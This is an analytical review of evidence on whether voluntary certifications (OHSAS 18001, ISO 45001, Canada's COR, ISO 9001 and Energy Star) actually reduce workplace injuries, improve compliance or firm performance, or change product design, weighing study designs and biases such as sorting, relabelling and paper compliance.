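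Workplaces that became certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and certification seems to have reduced them further. Using a matched comparison with difference-in-differences, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification cut total cases by 20% and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%. If that is right, the certificate is useful both to a buyer looking for a safe supplier and to a government that wants fewer injuries. The main doubt, as with any difference-in-differences study, is that something else may have changed at the certified workplaces in the same years.

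The Danish results are less encouraging. Dyreborg and colleagues compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the certified group's rate of severe accidents was already 14% lower than the uncertified group's (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98). Three years after certification, it was 15% lower (0.85, 0.75 to 0.97). The certified workplaces were safer throughout, but the gap did not widen. They also did not improve relative to the others when the researchers counted all reportable accidents.

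Dyreborg and colleagues could not tell whether the early lead came from sorting or preparation, but the timing seems to favour sorting. If OHSAS 18001 takes about as long to implement as ISO 9000 (6 to 18 months), most of the preparation happened in the two years before certification, and its benefit should have appeared as a further fall in injuries by the follow-up. But some firms probably work on safety for years before they ask for an audit.

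The Danish estimates are also not very precise. A rough calculation that treats the two ratios as independent gives a range for the true change from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 18%. That range is hard to reconcile with the American estimate of a 20% fall, but a smaller benefit is still possible.

Danish workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 had 15% fewer injuries than uncertified ones at follow-up, but nearly all of that gap existed two years before certification. The literature comparison in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* incorrectly lists the gap as a reduction due to OHSAS 18001, similar to some of the reductions in Canada.

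*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which counted as certified. Interviewers asked managers about accidents over the previous two years. Across 51 branches of the economy, those with higher accident rates tended to have a larger share of certified firms (the correlation was 0.63 for minor accidents and 0.62 for serious ones). In construction, 45% of firms were certified, compared with 29% in public administration and education, where minor accidents were about one-eighth as common.

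Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that OHSAS 18001 suffers from adverse selection. On their account, firms in dangerous industries are under pressure to look responsible, and many adopt the standard for its image. But a pattern across industries need not hold within them. Builders may be more likely than schools to certify because building is dangerous, while the builders that certify are the more careful ones. The survey's figures for construction fit that possibility:

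| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, all industries | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Minor, construction | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Serious, all industries | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Serious, construction | 0.64 | 5.33 |
| Fatal, all industries | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The two construction gaps are statistically significant, but the certified builders were larger, and large firms had fewer minor accidents per worker. After adjusting for size and broad sector, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents, but there was no reliable difference in serious ones. The model explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents, which Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues take as a sign that the link is weak. That seems too harsh, because whether a firm with a dozen employees has an accident in a given year is largely luck, and no model would explain much of the variation.

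In the last row of the table, the death rate is more than ten times higher in certified firms, but this probably reflects only a few deaths. The difference came mainly from mining and manufacturing, where only about 170 of the firms surveyed were certified. The figures appear to be averages of each firm's own rate. If so, one death at a firm of ten people counts as 100 per 1,000, and three or four such deaths would be enough to produce the difference.

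The survey may also have misclassified some firms as certified. More than half of the firms surveyed had fewer than 50 employees, yet 37% of the sample counted as certified. Interviewers checked answers against outside records only where they could, so some managers may have been describing an uncertified safety system.

Other Spanish research is more favourable, according to the summary by Madsen and colleagues. Abad and colleagues found in 2013 that accident rates fell at 149 certified firms, and fell further the longer firms stayed certified. Lafuente and Abad (2018), in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001*, found a larger effect in manufacturing than in construction or offices.

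The Korean study used a 2021 national survey to examine ISO 45001 itself. Joo and Baek paired 652 certified factories with uncertified ones that had a similar number of employees, the same arrangements for a safety department and the same status under an older Korean standard. On scales from 1 to 5, certified factories scored higher for making safety part of everyday management (4.60 against 4.52), for commitment from top management (4.36 against 4.18) and for workers' participation (4.32 against 4.16). But neither injuries nor deaths differed significantly between the two groups.

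Joo and Baek's result is weak evidence that the certificate does nothing. Certified factories averaged 0.24 injuries, about a quarter fewer than the 0.33 at other factories. Most of the factories had fewer than 50 workers, so injuries were rare and a real difference would be hard to tell from chance. ISO 45001 had existed for only three years. The data came from a single survey, so Joo and Baek could not see whether the factories had changed.

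### Canada's Certificate of Recognition

Canada has its own audited scheme, the Certificate of Recognition (COR), which began in Alberta's construction industry in the 1990s. Most provinces and territories now offer it in some form. To earn it, an employer has to run a safety management system and pass an audit of it. In British Columbia's construction industry, the pass mark is 80%.

Employers have a financial reason to join, since many get a discount on the premium they pay to the provincial insurer that compensates injured workers. In British Columbia the discount is 10% of the base premium, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*. In some industries a COR also helps a firm win contracts.

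Research teams that included Chris McLeod of the University of British Columbia used insurance claims to evaluate COR in several provinces. They usually combined matching with difference-in-differences, so their rate ratios compare how much injury rates changed at certified and uncertified firms, while the Danish ratios compare the two groups' accident rates at one time. Suppose that lost-time injuries per 100 workers fall from 2.0 to 1.6 at uncertified firms, which is 80% of the old rate, and from 2.0 to 1.2 at certified firms, which is 60%. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75, so the estimated effect of certification is a 25% reduction beyond the change at uncertified firms. If the two groups' rates had differed by the same proportion all along, the ratio would be 1.

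In British Columbia and Alberta, certified firms reduced lost-time injuries by 12% to 14% more than similar uncertified firms between 2001 and 2016, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). The results were similar with and without matching.

McLeod and Macpherson (2024) later reported fuller results for Alberta in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*, which covered 14,377 certified firms and 11,338 matched firms between 2000 and 2015. In Ontario, where far fewer firms were in the programme, Macpherson and McLeod (2026, *Journal of Safety Research*) compared 346 certified firms with 310 others between 2009 and 2020.

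| Province | Injuries counted | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | Lost-time | 0.86 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Alberta | Disabling | 0.97 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Ontario | Lost-time | 0.72 | 0.63–0.84 |
| Ontario | High-impact | 0.80 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Ontario | No lost time | 1.00 | 0.92–1.08 |

The largest estimate here is a 28% reduction in lost-time injuries in Ontario, but the gains came from large construction firms and firms with recent certificates. The researchers found no effect in small firms or outside construction.

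### Ontario's programme that pays for progress

Ontario's Health and Safety Excellence program, which researchers evaluated during the pandemic, rewards each step a firm takes, whereas COR rewards a firm for having a system that passes. *Exploring the implementation of a new voluntary occupational health and safety program* (Sharpe, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A firm signs up with an approved private consultant, assesses its own safety arrangements and chooses up to five topics from a list of 41, ranging from first aid to internal audits. It then has a year to put them into practice.

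The firm submits a written account with photographs, videos or documents, and a validator decides whether the topic is complete. Each completed topic earns a rebate on the firm's premium. Only new or significantly improved measures count, which addresses the problem of sorting because a firm can't collect a rebate for precautions it was already taking.

The programme is also better suited to evaluation than most, because the preparation effect is less of a problem. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* tracks firms from enrolment, before they do most of the work, and excludes firms with a COR so that the older scheme could not inflate the results.

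Among firms that joined in the first five months, lost-time injuries fell by 9% more than at matched firms once the researchers removed COVID-19 claims. With those claims included, the ratio was 1.03, which is no reduction at all. The effect also took time to appear, and it depended heavily on the industry. These are the ratios without COVID-19 claims, by year since enrolment:

| Year | Manufacturing | Construction | Healthcare |
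|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.22 |

Only the manufacturing figures for years 2 to 4 are statistically significant, but they form a steady trend, as expected if firms add a few measures each year. The healthcare ratios rise instead. The evaluators attribute the lack of benefit to the pandemic's strain on health workers. But the comparison firms were in healthcare too, so this explains the result only if the pandemic hit the participants harder. That is possible if the firms under the most strain were more likely to seek help with safety.

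Firms that had taken part in an earlier Ontario safety scheme, called Safety Groups, showed no significant reduction in injuries. Firms without that experience had 16% fewer lost-time injuries than expected by the fourth year, probably because they had more safety problems left to fix.

### Fewer injuries, or different records

A lost-time injury is one that keeps the worker away beyond the day of the accident. An employer can therefore lower its count of these injuries by giving injured workers lighter duties instead of time off. This may help them recover, but it doesn't prevent the injuries.

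In Alberta, certified firms reduced lost-time injuries by 14% more than other firms, but they reduced disabling injuries, which also include cases where the injured person continues on modified work, by only 3% more. Part of the drop in lost-time injuries therefore seems to have come from moving injured people to modified work. As an invented example, suppose a group of firms would have had 100 disabling injuries without certification, 50 with lost time and 50 with modified work. If certification cuts lost-time injuries by seven, to 43, but all disabling injuries by only three, to 97, then modified-work cases must rise to 54.

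Relabelling is a less convincing explanation for the decline in Ontario. If firms had moved cases out of the lost-time category, injuries without lost time should have risen, but the estimate shows no change. High-impact injuries such as skull fractures, which are hard to reclassify, also fell by 20%. Relabelling could still account for part of the effect, because a true decline in the broad category of injuries without lost time might have hidden the cases that moved into it.

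In the American data, cases involving job transfers or restricted duties fell by 24%. Those cases should have become more common if certified plants were keeping injured people at work to avoid recording lost days, so the American result is the hardest to attribute to relabelling.

Fuller reporting can also make certified firms look worse than they are. *Forekomst af anmeldte arbejdsulykker og erhvervssygdomme på certificerede virksomheder* (2016), a memo from Denmark's workplace inspectorate, Arbejdstilsynet, found a higher rate of reported accidents at certified workplaces than at uncertified ones. After adjustment for workplace size, certified workplaces reported significantly more accidents in seven of 14 industries and significantly fewer in none.

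Only about half of the accidents that Danish employers must report reach the inspectorate. A certified employer has to keep procedures for obeying safety law, including the duty to report, so it probably reports a larger share. If certified firms reported every accident and others reported half, certified firms would appear to have twice as many accidents as equally safe uncertified ones. The gap in reported accidents between certified and uncertified workplaces was considerably smaller for accidents expected to cause more than three weeks' absence, which employers are less likely to leave out.

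But fuller reporting can't explain the whole gap. Certified workplaces also had higher rates of reported mental illness, muscle and joint disorders and skin disease, and doctors file most of those reports whether or not the employer is certified. Arbejdstilsynet did not adjust for how much of the work was manual, so the kind of job may explain part of the difference. Dyreborg and colleagues matched their workplaces, used an insurance register and found fewer severe accidents at certified ones. Their study is the better guide to which Danish workplaces are safer, though the inspectorate's figures show how much the answer can depend on which records are used.

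### What certified workplaces do differently

If certification prevents injuries, certified workplaces should do more than write procedures. Madsen and colleagues tested this by comparing 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces, all with a safety committee. They scored each workplace from 0 to 100 on 12 scales, using answers from employers' and employees' representatives. Five scales covered procedures, such as how managers plan and organise safety, and seven covered practical measures against accidents, bullying, chemicals and other hazards.

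Certified workplaces scored higher on 10 of the 12 scales. The largest gap, 87 against 60, was in making safety part of ordinary management. Certified workplaces also scored higher on preventing accidents (81 against 72) and reducing physical risks (55 against 45). The two scales without a difference were both about workplace risk assessments, which Danish law requires of all workplaces. This may be one reason OHSAS 18001 added so little to safety in Denmark, since certification changes less where the law already requires much of what a standard contains.

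Madsen and colleagues also looked for firms that had procedures on paper but did not put them into practice. They rated a workplace weak on procedures or practice if its score fell within the range of the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

| Procedures and practice | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 69% | 45% |
| Strong procedures, weak practice | 15% | 15% |
| Weak procedures, strong practice | 10% | 15% |
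| Both weak | 7% | 25% |

Certified and uncertified workplaces were equally likely to have strong procedures but weak practice (second row), the combination that would suggest certification was for show. Among workplaces with strong procedures, about 18% of the certified ones were weak in practice, compared with 25% of the others. Most certificates therefore do not seem to be for show. Still, about one in 15 certified workplaces was weak in both procedures and practice, and had presumably passed an audit anyway.

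These scores are self-reported, and people at a certified workplace know what a good answer sounds like. A single survey also can't show whether certification caused the better practice, but it does show that procedures usually carry over into practice, which is the step that could most easily fail.

In British Columbia, too, construction firms that scored 96% to 100% on their audits had clearly lower injury rates than those that barely passed at 80%, McLeod reported in the presentation covered by the Institute for Work & Health. Six of the 14 parts of the audit accounted for most of the difference, especially investigating and reporting incidents and assessing and controlling hazards. A firm could therefore pass while doing badly on those parts. The finding doesn't show that raising a score would prevent injuries, since firms that were already safe may score well.

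### Why the results disagree

*Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, a literature review, cites 12 works for the view that standards such as OHSAS 18001 improve safety and 10 for the view that they make no clear difference. Some of the disagreement comes from research design. The large Spanish survey and the Korean one each looked at firms only once, so they could not measure improvement. If dangerous workplaces certified and then got safer, we would expect such surveys to find no difference.

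Preparation before the audit doesn't explain why the American and Danish results differ, because the Danish researchers looked back two years and still found no further fall in injuries.

Firm size probably matters. In Alberta, the version of COR for employers with up to ten workers had no detectable effect, and the Ontario studies found little effect among small firms. Small firms are harder to study because they have few injuries to count, but there are also practical reasons to expect a smaller effect. Sharpe and colleagues interviewed people at 71 firms in the newer Ontario programme and heard that small firms lacked the resources to take part easily. Large firms with advanced safety systems also struggled, as did firms whose working conditions kept changing.

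Results in construction vary widely, perhaps because conditions on a building site change every few months. In the Danish survey, certified construction firms had much better procedures than uncertified ones (77 against 66), but their practices were only slightly better, and that difference was not statistically significant (60 against 56). In Ontario, the newer programme had no clear effect in construction, but COR's gains were largest in that industry.

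COR reduced injuries in construction and manufacturing in both British Columbia and Alberta. It reduced injuries in forestry and in oil and gas only in British Columbia, and in transport only in Alberta. Since the results vary between the two provinces, some of the differences between industries are probably due to chance or to how local auditors and safety associations run the scheme.

Money is another possible explanation. The Canadian schemes pay firms, while Denmark exempted certified workplaces from some inspections, which might have reduced the pressure on them. But a cash reward can't be essential, because the American estimate of 20% came from a certificate with no insurance rebate. Nobody has compared the same scheme with and without a rebate. In Canada the reward may also have changed which firms applied, and perhaps how they handled claims. In the newer Ontario programme, firms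 that completed at least one set of topics had a reduction in lost-time injuries only when the evaluators excluded COVID-19 claims, and the evaluators warn that these firms may also have learned to manage claims more efficiently.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that firms certify when they are about to improve anyway. Macpherson and McLeod raise it for Ontario's construction firms, where they found the largest effect. A builder may certify to win contracts from big clients, and those clients may also insist on safer scaffolding and stricter site rules. Matching on size and industry would not remove this bias. Difference-in-differences would not remove it either, because the clients make their demands at about the same time as the builder certifies. The same could be true of American plants whose customers expected OHSAS 18001.

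Researchers could test whether COR certification itself reduces injuries by comparing firms that just passed the audit with firms that just failed, but nobody seems to have done this. The pass mark for British Columbia's construction firms is 80%, so the comparison would be possible there if researchers could get records of the failures. McLeod compared the lowest-scoring certified firms with the highest-scoring ones, which shows that the audit measures something relevant to injuries but not whether certification affects them.

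## What ISO 9001 changed: sales, compliance and how long it lasted

ISO 9001 is older than the safety certificates, and far more firms hold it. Corbett and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 560,000 sites in 159 countries had adopted the ISO 9000 series by the end of 2001. Older studies use the name "ISO 9000" because, until 2000, firms could certify to ISO 9001, 9002 or 9003, depending on how much of their work they wanted to cover. The standard is meant to ensure consistent output that satisfies customers. Any effect on workplace safety is a by-product, but quality and product safety are hard to separate in industries such as medical devices, where a badly made product can injure someone.

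### What the auditor looks at

An ISO 9001 auditor examines how a firm works but doesn't test its products. At a small company that machines steel valves, for example, the auditor first reads the documented procedures to see whether they cover what the standard requires. On site, the auditor might pick a past order and check the records to see which drawing the machinist used, whether anyone had calibrated the gauge, and who signed off the finished valves.

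The auditor also checks corrective action, meaning what the firm does after something goes wrong. If a customer returned a batch, the firm should be able to show that it recorded the fault, looked for the cause, changed something and later checked that the change had worked. A gap in this is called a "nonconformity". The firm must correct a serious one before the certification body will issue the certificate, but a plan to correct it is usually enough for a minor one.

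The certificate lasts three years. The certification body comes back at least once a year for a shorter check of part of the system and repeats the full audit before the certificate expires. The firm generally knows the dates in advance, and the auditor sees only a sample of its work.

### Sales and profits

Certification seems to bring in orders. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed 19,713 American manufacturing plants over 11 years. Plants grew faster after certification, especially where buyers had many suppliers to choose from, but their operational performance did not change significantly.

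This pattern points to signalling. If the certificate raised sales by making plants more efficient, their operations should show it, and the gain should be about as large in a market with five suppliers as in one with 500. A signal is worth more in the larger market, because a buyer can visit five suppliers but, faced with 500, may start by ruling out those without a certificate. The timing also fits signalling, because buyers can't see a certificate until the plant has it.

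Signalling is still a better explanation for the sales growth than the possibility that plants already about to expand certify as part of the expansion. A plant may do this because, for example, a new customer has decided to award it a contract but wants the certificate before signing. Sales would then rise after certification even though the certificate had persuaded nobody, but that wouldn't obviously produce more growth in crowded markets. The finding on operational performance is weaker evidence, since a plant can improve in ways that the available measures miss.

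Corbett and colleagues studied listed companies instead of individual plants, and they did find operational gains. This table shows how far certified firms had pulled ahead of matched uncertified ones in their main comparison, counting from two years before certification. Both results columns are in percentage points.

| Time | Firms with data | Return on assets | Production costs as a share of sales |
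|---|---|---|---|
| Year of certification | 554 | +2.1 | −1.0 |
| One year later | 363 | +1.9 | −1.3 |
| Two years later | 233 | +3.2 | −2.5 |
| Three years later | 147 | +3.9 | −3.3 |

These effects are large. The certified firms started with an average return on assets of 15.7%, so a gain of 3.9 points is a relative increase of 25%. The effect at a certified site might be even larger, because a certificate covers one site while the profit figures cover the whole company. But Corbett and colleagues think the gains are too big to come from ISO 9000 alone, and that other management changes probably contributed.

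Sales also grew faster at the certified firms, by an average of 3.7 percentage points in the year of certification and 4.9 in the year after. The medians were only about 1.5 points, so a few fast-growing firms pulled the averages up. Assets grew quickly as well, and there was no lasting gain in sales per dollar of assets.

Both studies find that sales rise around certification, but they disagree about whether production improves. Part of the disagreement may come from the cost measure, because production costs fall as a share of sales when a firm becomes more efficient and also when it charges more. Suppose a product costs 63 to make and sells for 100. If a certificate lets the firm charge 105.5, the cost share drops from 63% to 59.7%, which matches the whole 3.3-point fall in the table without any change in production. Corbett and colleagues mention that certification may relieve pressure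 on prices. However, higher prices can't easily account for everything, because the median certified firm's cost share had already fallen by 0.4 points relative to its match in the year before certification, when it had no certificate to show customers.

The total gains in the table also rise because the firms behind them change from row to row. The average yearly changes in return on assets from the year of certification onwards were −0.3, +0.4 and −0.5 points, which add up to a small loss, yet the total gain nearly doubled, from 2.1 to 3.9 points. The data stopped in 1997, so only firms that had certified by 1994 could have three years of later results, and those firms had gained more.

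The published averages allow a rough estimate of the difference. The 147 firms with a third year of data ended that year 3.9 points ahead after losing 0.5 during it, so they must have been about 4.5 points ahead in the second year. The average for all 233 firms in the second year was 3.2, so the other 86 must have been only about 1.0 point ahead. The 147 firms did better than the 86 whichever of the six control groups is used, but the gap ranges from 0.8 to 4.2 points. Some of the 86 may have certified early and then dropped out of the data, perhaps after a takeover. Still, the figures suggest that certifying early brought a larger gain than certifying late.

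Results from other countries are less favourable. Corbett and colleagues cite studies in Brazil and Spain that found no effect on performance, and another Spanish study that found share prices rose only on the day of certification. In the United States, small firms' shares rose when they announced their first certificate, but large firms' shares did not. This is again consistent with signalling, since investors already know a good deal about large firms and so learn less from a certificate.

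### Survival, pay and injuries

Levine and Toffel studied what happened to workers at certified firms in California. Most of the companies were small. A typical adopter had about 25 employees and $3 million in annual sales, according to the study's online appendix. Among companies that stayed in business, those that adopted ISO 9001 saw sales, employment, payroll and average annual earnings grow faster than at their matches. Higher average earnings need not mean that anyone got a pay rise, because a growing firm may also hire more skilled people or offer longer hours.

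The difference in survival is probably too large for the certificate to explain. Across 1,244 firms, adopters were about 4.5 percentage points more likely than non-adopters to survive to the end of the data. When the researchers compared each adopter with its match, the adopter's odds of surviving were 21 times as high. That estimate uses only 47 pairs (94 firms), because pairs in which both firms survived don't affect it. If the paired firms had differed only in certification, odds of 21 to 1 would mean that the uncertified firm closed in about 45 of the pairs and the adopter in about two.

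Much of the survival gap probably exists because firms that expect to close don't spend a year preparing for an audit. Documented procedures seem unlikely to prevent nearly all closures. Levine and Toffel checked for one such difference between adopters and other firms, and found that adopters and their matches had similar credit ratings and similar records of paying bills on time. But a credit rating doesn't show that the owner plans to retire next year or has just heard that the main customer is leaving.

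Injury rates declined slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not. Total cost is a noisy measure because one serious back injury can cost more than dozens of cuts and bruises. A modest fall in minor injuries would hardly affect it.

The appendix also gives a reason to doubt that the certificate caused the decline. In the years before adoption, injury rates rose by roughly 16% and injury costs by about 25% at the future adopters, while both fell by 4% at their matches. If some of that rise was bad luck, injuries would have tended to fall back afterwards even without a certificate. But if the adopters really were becoming more dangerous, perhaps because they were growing fast, a certificate that merely halted the trend would have done more good than the figures suggest.

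Firms whose employees did riskier work were less likely to adopt ISO 9001. A simple comparison of injuries at certified and uncertified firms would therefore have made certification look better for safety than it was.

*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) reports a link between ISO 9001 and safety on a much larger scale, using data on 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. It estimates that a 1% increase in a country's number of certificates is associated with a 0.04% decline in its rate of occupational injuries. The paper suggests that some of the practices that lead to bad products, such as disorganised work, also hurt people. The link was stronger in countries where the law protected workers' rights poorly, which the paper interprets as a sign that voluntary standards can partly make up for weak law.

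At that rate, a country that doubled its certificates would have about 2.7% fewer injuries. A drop that large is hard to explain by improvements at certified firms alone. Suppose certified firms employ 5% of a country's workers and their share doubles to 10%. If the newly certified firms had an average injury rate, they would account for five of every 100 injuries. To cut the national total by 2.7, they would have to prevent more than half of their own injuries, but Levine and Toffel found only a slight decline.

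More likely, certificates spread in countries that are also changing in other ways. A country that moves from farming and mining into making electronics for export will gain ISO 9001 certificates and have fewer injuries, even if no certified factory becomes safer. Countries with weak protection for workers may also record injuries poorly. National totals can't show whether injuries fell at the certified firms or somewhere else.

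### Compliance at medical device plants

ISO 9001 is supposed to make a firm follow sound procedures, which profits and injuries reflect only indirectly. Testing this directly requires someone other than the firm's paid auditor to look at the procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this when it inspects American makers of medical devices. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999) sets out how its staff should assess whether a manufacturer complies with the Quality System Regulation, the legal rules on how firms design and make devices.

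An FDA investigator looks at much the same things as an ISO auditor, including manufacturing processes, records and corrective action, but has legal authority and doesn't work for the plant. ISO 13485 is the medical device version of the standard. A trade article about it, BONEZONE's *Don’t Treat Your FDA Inspection Like an ISO Audit*, calls the ISO audit "more of a business deal than a compliance hurdle".

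*The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015) used FDA inspection results to compare certified device plants with matched uncertified ones over time. Plants that certified early, while the standard was still spreading through the industry, complied significantly better than their matches. Plants that certified later had a smaller advantage. Compliance also deteriorated with time after certification.

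The better compliance of early adopters could be sorting, since a plant that seeks out a new and unfamiliar standard is probably well run already. Sorting doesn't explain the later decline as easily, because plants that had always been better should have stayed better. The decline suggests that preparing for the audit raised compliance for a while and that the effort then slackened. Alternatively, plants may tend to apply when they happen to be at their best, in which case some decline was to be expected.

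Early adopters were further ahead of their matches than late adopters were, even though at any given date they had held the certificate for longer and their compliance had had more time to slip. The difference between the two groups at the time of certification was therefore probably greater than the averages show.

Evidence is mixed on whether gains from safety certificates last. In Ontario, the gains came mainly from recently certified firms, while certified firms in Spain kept improving. Certified firms evidently don't have to backslide, though a yearly check doesn't prevent it. The studies also measure different things. Worse compliance at a device plant does not necessarily mean more dangerous products, because an FDA inspector may find a missing signature in the file of a good device.

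### Paper compliance and late adopters

The most worrying explanation for the weaker results of late adopters is paper compliance, in which a firm writes procedures for the auditor and doesn't follow them. The valve company's manual might require monthly gauge calibration that nobody does, and a clerk might fill in a year's worth of records the week before the audit. The auditor, who has two days and a sample of the files, would see a complete log even though the machinists work as they did before.

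A firm that complies only on paper pays for the certificate and the paperwork but gets none of the benefits that better procedures are supposed to bring. It can still get the extra sales if its customers look only at the certificate. How often auditors catch paper compliance depends on how carefully they look and whether they want to find it.

Corbett and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some firms take the standard's principles seriously while others do the minimum needed to pass. They also cite an American survey in which firms gained more from ISO 9000 when they went beyond its requirements, and an Australian one in which firms with a wider range of reasons for certifying reported better performance. Both surveys relied on firms' own reports, but the results fit the idea that the benefits depend heavily on how seriously a firm takes certification.

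Late adopters of a standard are more likely to do the minimum. When a standard is new, few customers ask for it, so a firm that adopts it probably expects to work better as a result. Once many suppliers have the certificate, customers begin to require it, and firms with no interest in the procedures have to get it to keep their orders. In its answers to questions about the 2000 version of ISO 9001, the FDA said one reason device makers would want the certificate was that hospitals, clinics and doctors wanted them to have it. It also said it saw no safety or quality benefit in manufacturers completely changing their documentation to fit the new version, which ISO had reorganised around a firm's processes. A plant that rewrote its manuals anyway, to satisfy customers, would have done a lot of paperwork without making its devices safer.

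Passing also gets easier over time. The first applicants have to work out what the standard means for their factory, which forces them to think about how they do things. Later ones can buy ready-made procedures from a consultant and put their own name on them. By Spence's condition, that also weakens the certificate as a signal.

None of this shows that the late adopters in the device industry were faking compliance, because their lead over uncertified plants would also have shrunk if the uncertified plants had improved. There is good reason to think they did. In 1996 the FDA revised its Quality System Regulation to bring it closer to ISO 9001, so every plant selling devices in the United States had to do much of what the certificate requires. Certification would have added less than before, even at a plant that took it seriously. The smaller lead by itself fits both explanations. If paper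 compliance were the cause, late adopters should comply worse than early ones did at the same stage, whereas if the law were the cause, they should comply about as well and uncertified plants should catch up.

Paper compliance may also be less common than critics suppose. The Danish survey of safety management found no more sign of it at certified workplaces than at others, though a firm that fakes records for an auditor is unlikely to admit it in a survey.

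### Firms that lost the certificate

*The financial impact of a withdrawn ISO 9001 certificate* (Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2016) found no measurable financial harm to Portuguese companies that had lost their certificates. Losing a certificate should hurt a firm financially if the certificate brings in sales.

The certificate may never have been worth anything to these firms, or they may have let it lapse because they no longer needed it, for example because their remaining customers didn't ask for it. The firms that would lose the most without a certificate have every reason to keep paying the auditor, so they seldom appear among those that give it up. The Portuguese result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to them if they did.

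A signal may also matter most at the start of a relationship. A buyer new to the valve company can't tell whether its valves are good and may rely on the certificate. After five years of deliveries, that buyer knows from experience and has little reason to leave when the certificate lapses. Gaining certification could therefore raise a firm's sales, as it did in the American plants, while losing it could reduce them by less.

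The result is also compatible with real improvement, because a firm that has learned to trace its defects can keep doing so after it stops paying for audits. But a firm whose procedures existed only on paper would lose nothing except the certificate itself. Financial results can't distinguish between these two cases. FDA-style inspections could, if researchers compared plants that dropped the certificate with plants that kept it.

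## Energy Star: how manufacturers design products to the threshold

Energy Star, unlike ISO 9001, depends on a measurement of the product itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the label in 1992 for computers and monitors. It now covers more than 60 categories, from refrigerators to whole buildings, and has become a model for security marks on connected devices. Because the requirement is a number, a manufacturer knows in advance exactly how efficient its product has to be.

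For large appliances, EPA ties that number to the legal minimum for energy efficiency. Federal law limits the electricity a refrigerator may use in a year, with higher limits for larger models and for features such as an ice maker. To earn the label, a refrigerator has to use a certain percentage less than its limit. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) gives the percentage for full-size refrigerators as 10% until 2004, 15% until April 2008, and 20% until 2014. A model with a legal limit of 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year could therefore use no more than 450 to earn the label in 2003, and no more than 400 in 2009.

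Every product that qualifies gets the same label, however far it beats the requirement. Suppose the limit is 400 kWh and a manufacturer has a model that uses 410. Spending $5 on better insulation would bring it down to 400 and earn the label. Spending another $30 would save the customer another 60 kWh, but the label would be the same. Only customers who compare electricity use would notice the difference, so the manufacturer may well stop at 400.

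### How bunching shows that firms changed their products

Researchers can test whether manufacturers design to the threshold by plotting how far each model on sale falls below its legal limit on energy use. If manufacturers ignored the label, there would be no reason for many models to sit at exactly 20%, the label's threshold, and hardly any at 17% or 24%. A spike at the threshold, called bunching, suggests that firms aimed for it.

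The economist Sébastien Houde studied full-size refrigerators sold in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Most models either just met the legal minimum for efficiency or just met the Energy Star requirement, and few went beyond it. When EPA raised the requirement from 10% less energy than the legal limit to 15% less, and later to 20%, models clustered at the new level. EPA usually announces a new requirement a year ahead, and manufacturers brought out models that met it within that year. They then discontinued the models that had lost the label.

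The electricity limit differs with a refrigerator's size and type, and models of all sizes clustered at the limit for their own size. That makes it very unlikely that the spike arose because EPA set the limit where many models were going to be anyway, or because a better compressor happened to save about 20%. Nor does the spike come from good firms making certified models and bad firms making the rest, a kind of sorting that explains much about the management certificates, since each manufacturer tended to sell both kinds.

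The weak point in Houde's evidence is its reliance on figures reported by manufacturers. If a manufacturer reports 400 kWh for a model that uses 405, that model adds to the spike without any change in the product. Such underreporting did happen on a small scale. In January 2010, 21 refrigerator models lost the label because faulty testing had understated their consumption, a problem a competitor had reported to the government.

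Air conditioners bunched at the threshold in the same way. Dishwashers and clothes washers bunched less tightly, probably because their requirements cover both energy and water use, which makes it harder to meet the threshold exactly.

### What else comes with the label, and what it costs

Certified refrigerators also differ from others in ways that have little to do with electricity. This table compares models that never met the requirement with models that met the 20% requirement:

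| | Never certified | Certified at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 615 kWh | 504 kWh |
| Volume (adjusted, cubic feet) | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Has an ice maker | 40% | 71% |
| Stainless steel finish | 9% | 25% |
| Metal door handle | 15% | 30% |
| Average list price | $1,540 | $1,719 |

According to Houde, manufacturers put the label on the same refrigerators as expensive features such as metal handles, which save no electricity, because richer households are more likely to buy certified models. A shopper who only wants a low electricity bill may therefore have to pay for steel doors as well.

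This also means the $179 gap in list price mostly reflects a better refrigerator. To isolate the label's effect on price, Houde studied more than a thousand models that lost the label when the requirement rose in April 2008, even though the refrigerators themselves hadn't changed. Compared with other models, their list prices fell by 1.7% to 5.9% and the prices customers paid fell by 0.9% to 2.9%. But the recession was beginning, and retailers may have raised the prices of cheap, uncertified models as customers turned to them. When Houde left those models out of the comparison, most of the estimates for prices paid were indistinguishable from zero.

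The 21 models that lost the label in 2010 are a cleaner test, since nobody expected them to lose it. Their list prices fell permanently by about 6%. The prices customers paid fell by 1.4% to 4.1% and recovered after about 12 weeks. However, these refrigerators also had to display a higher figure for electricity use, which alone would have put off some customers.

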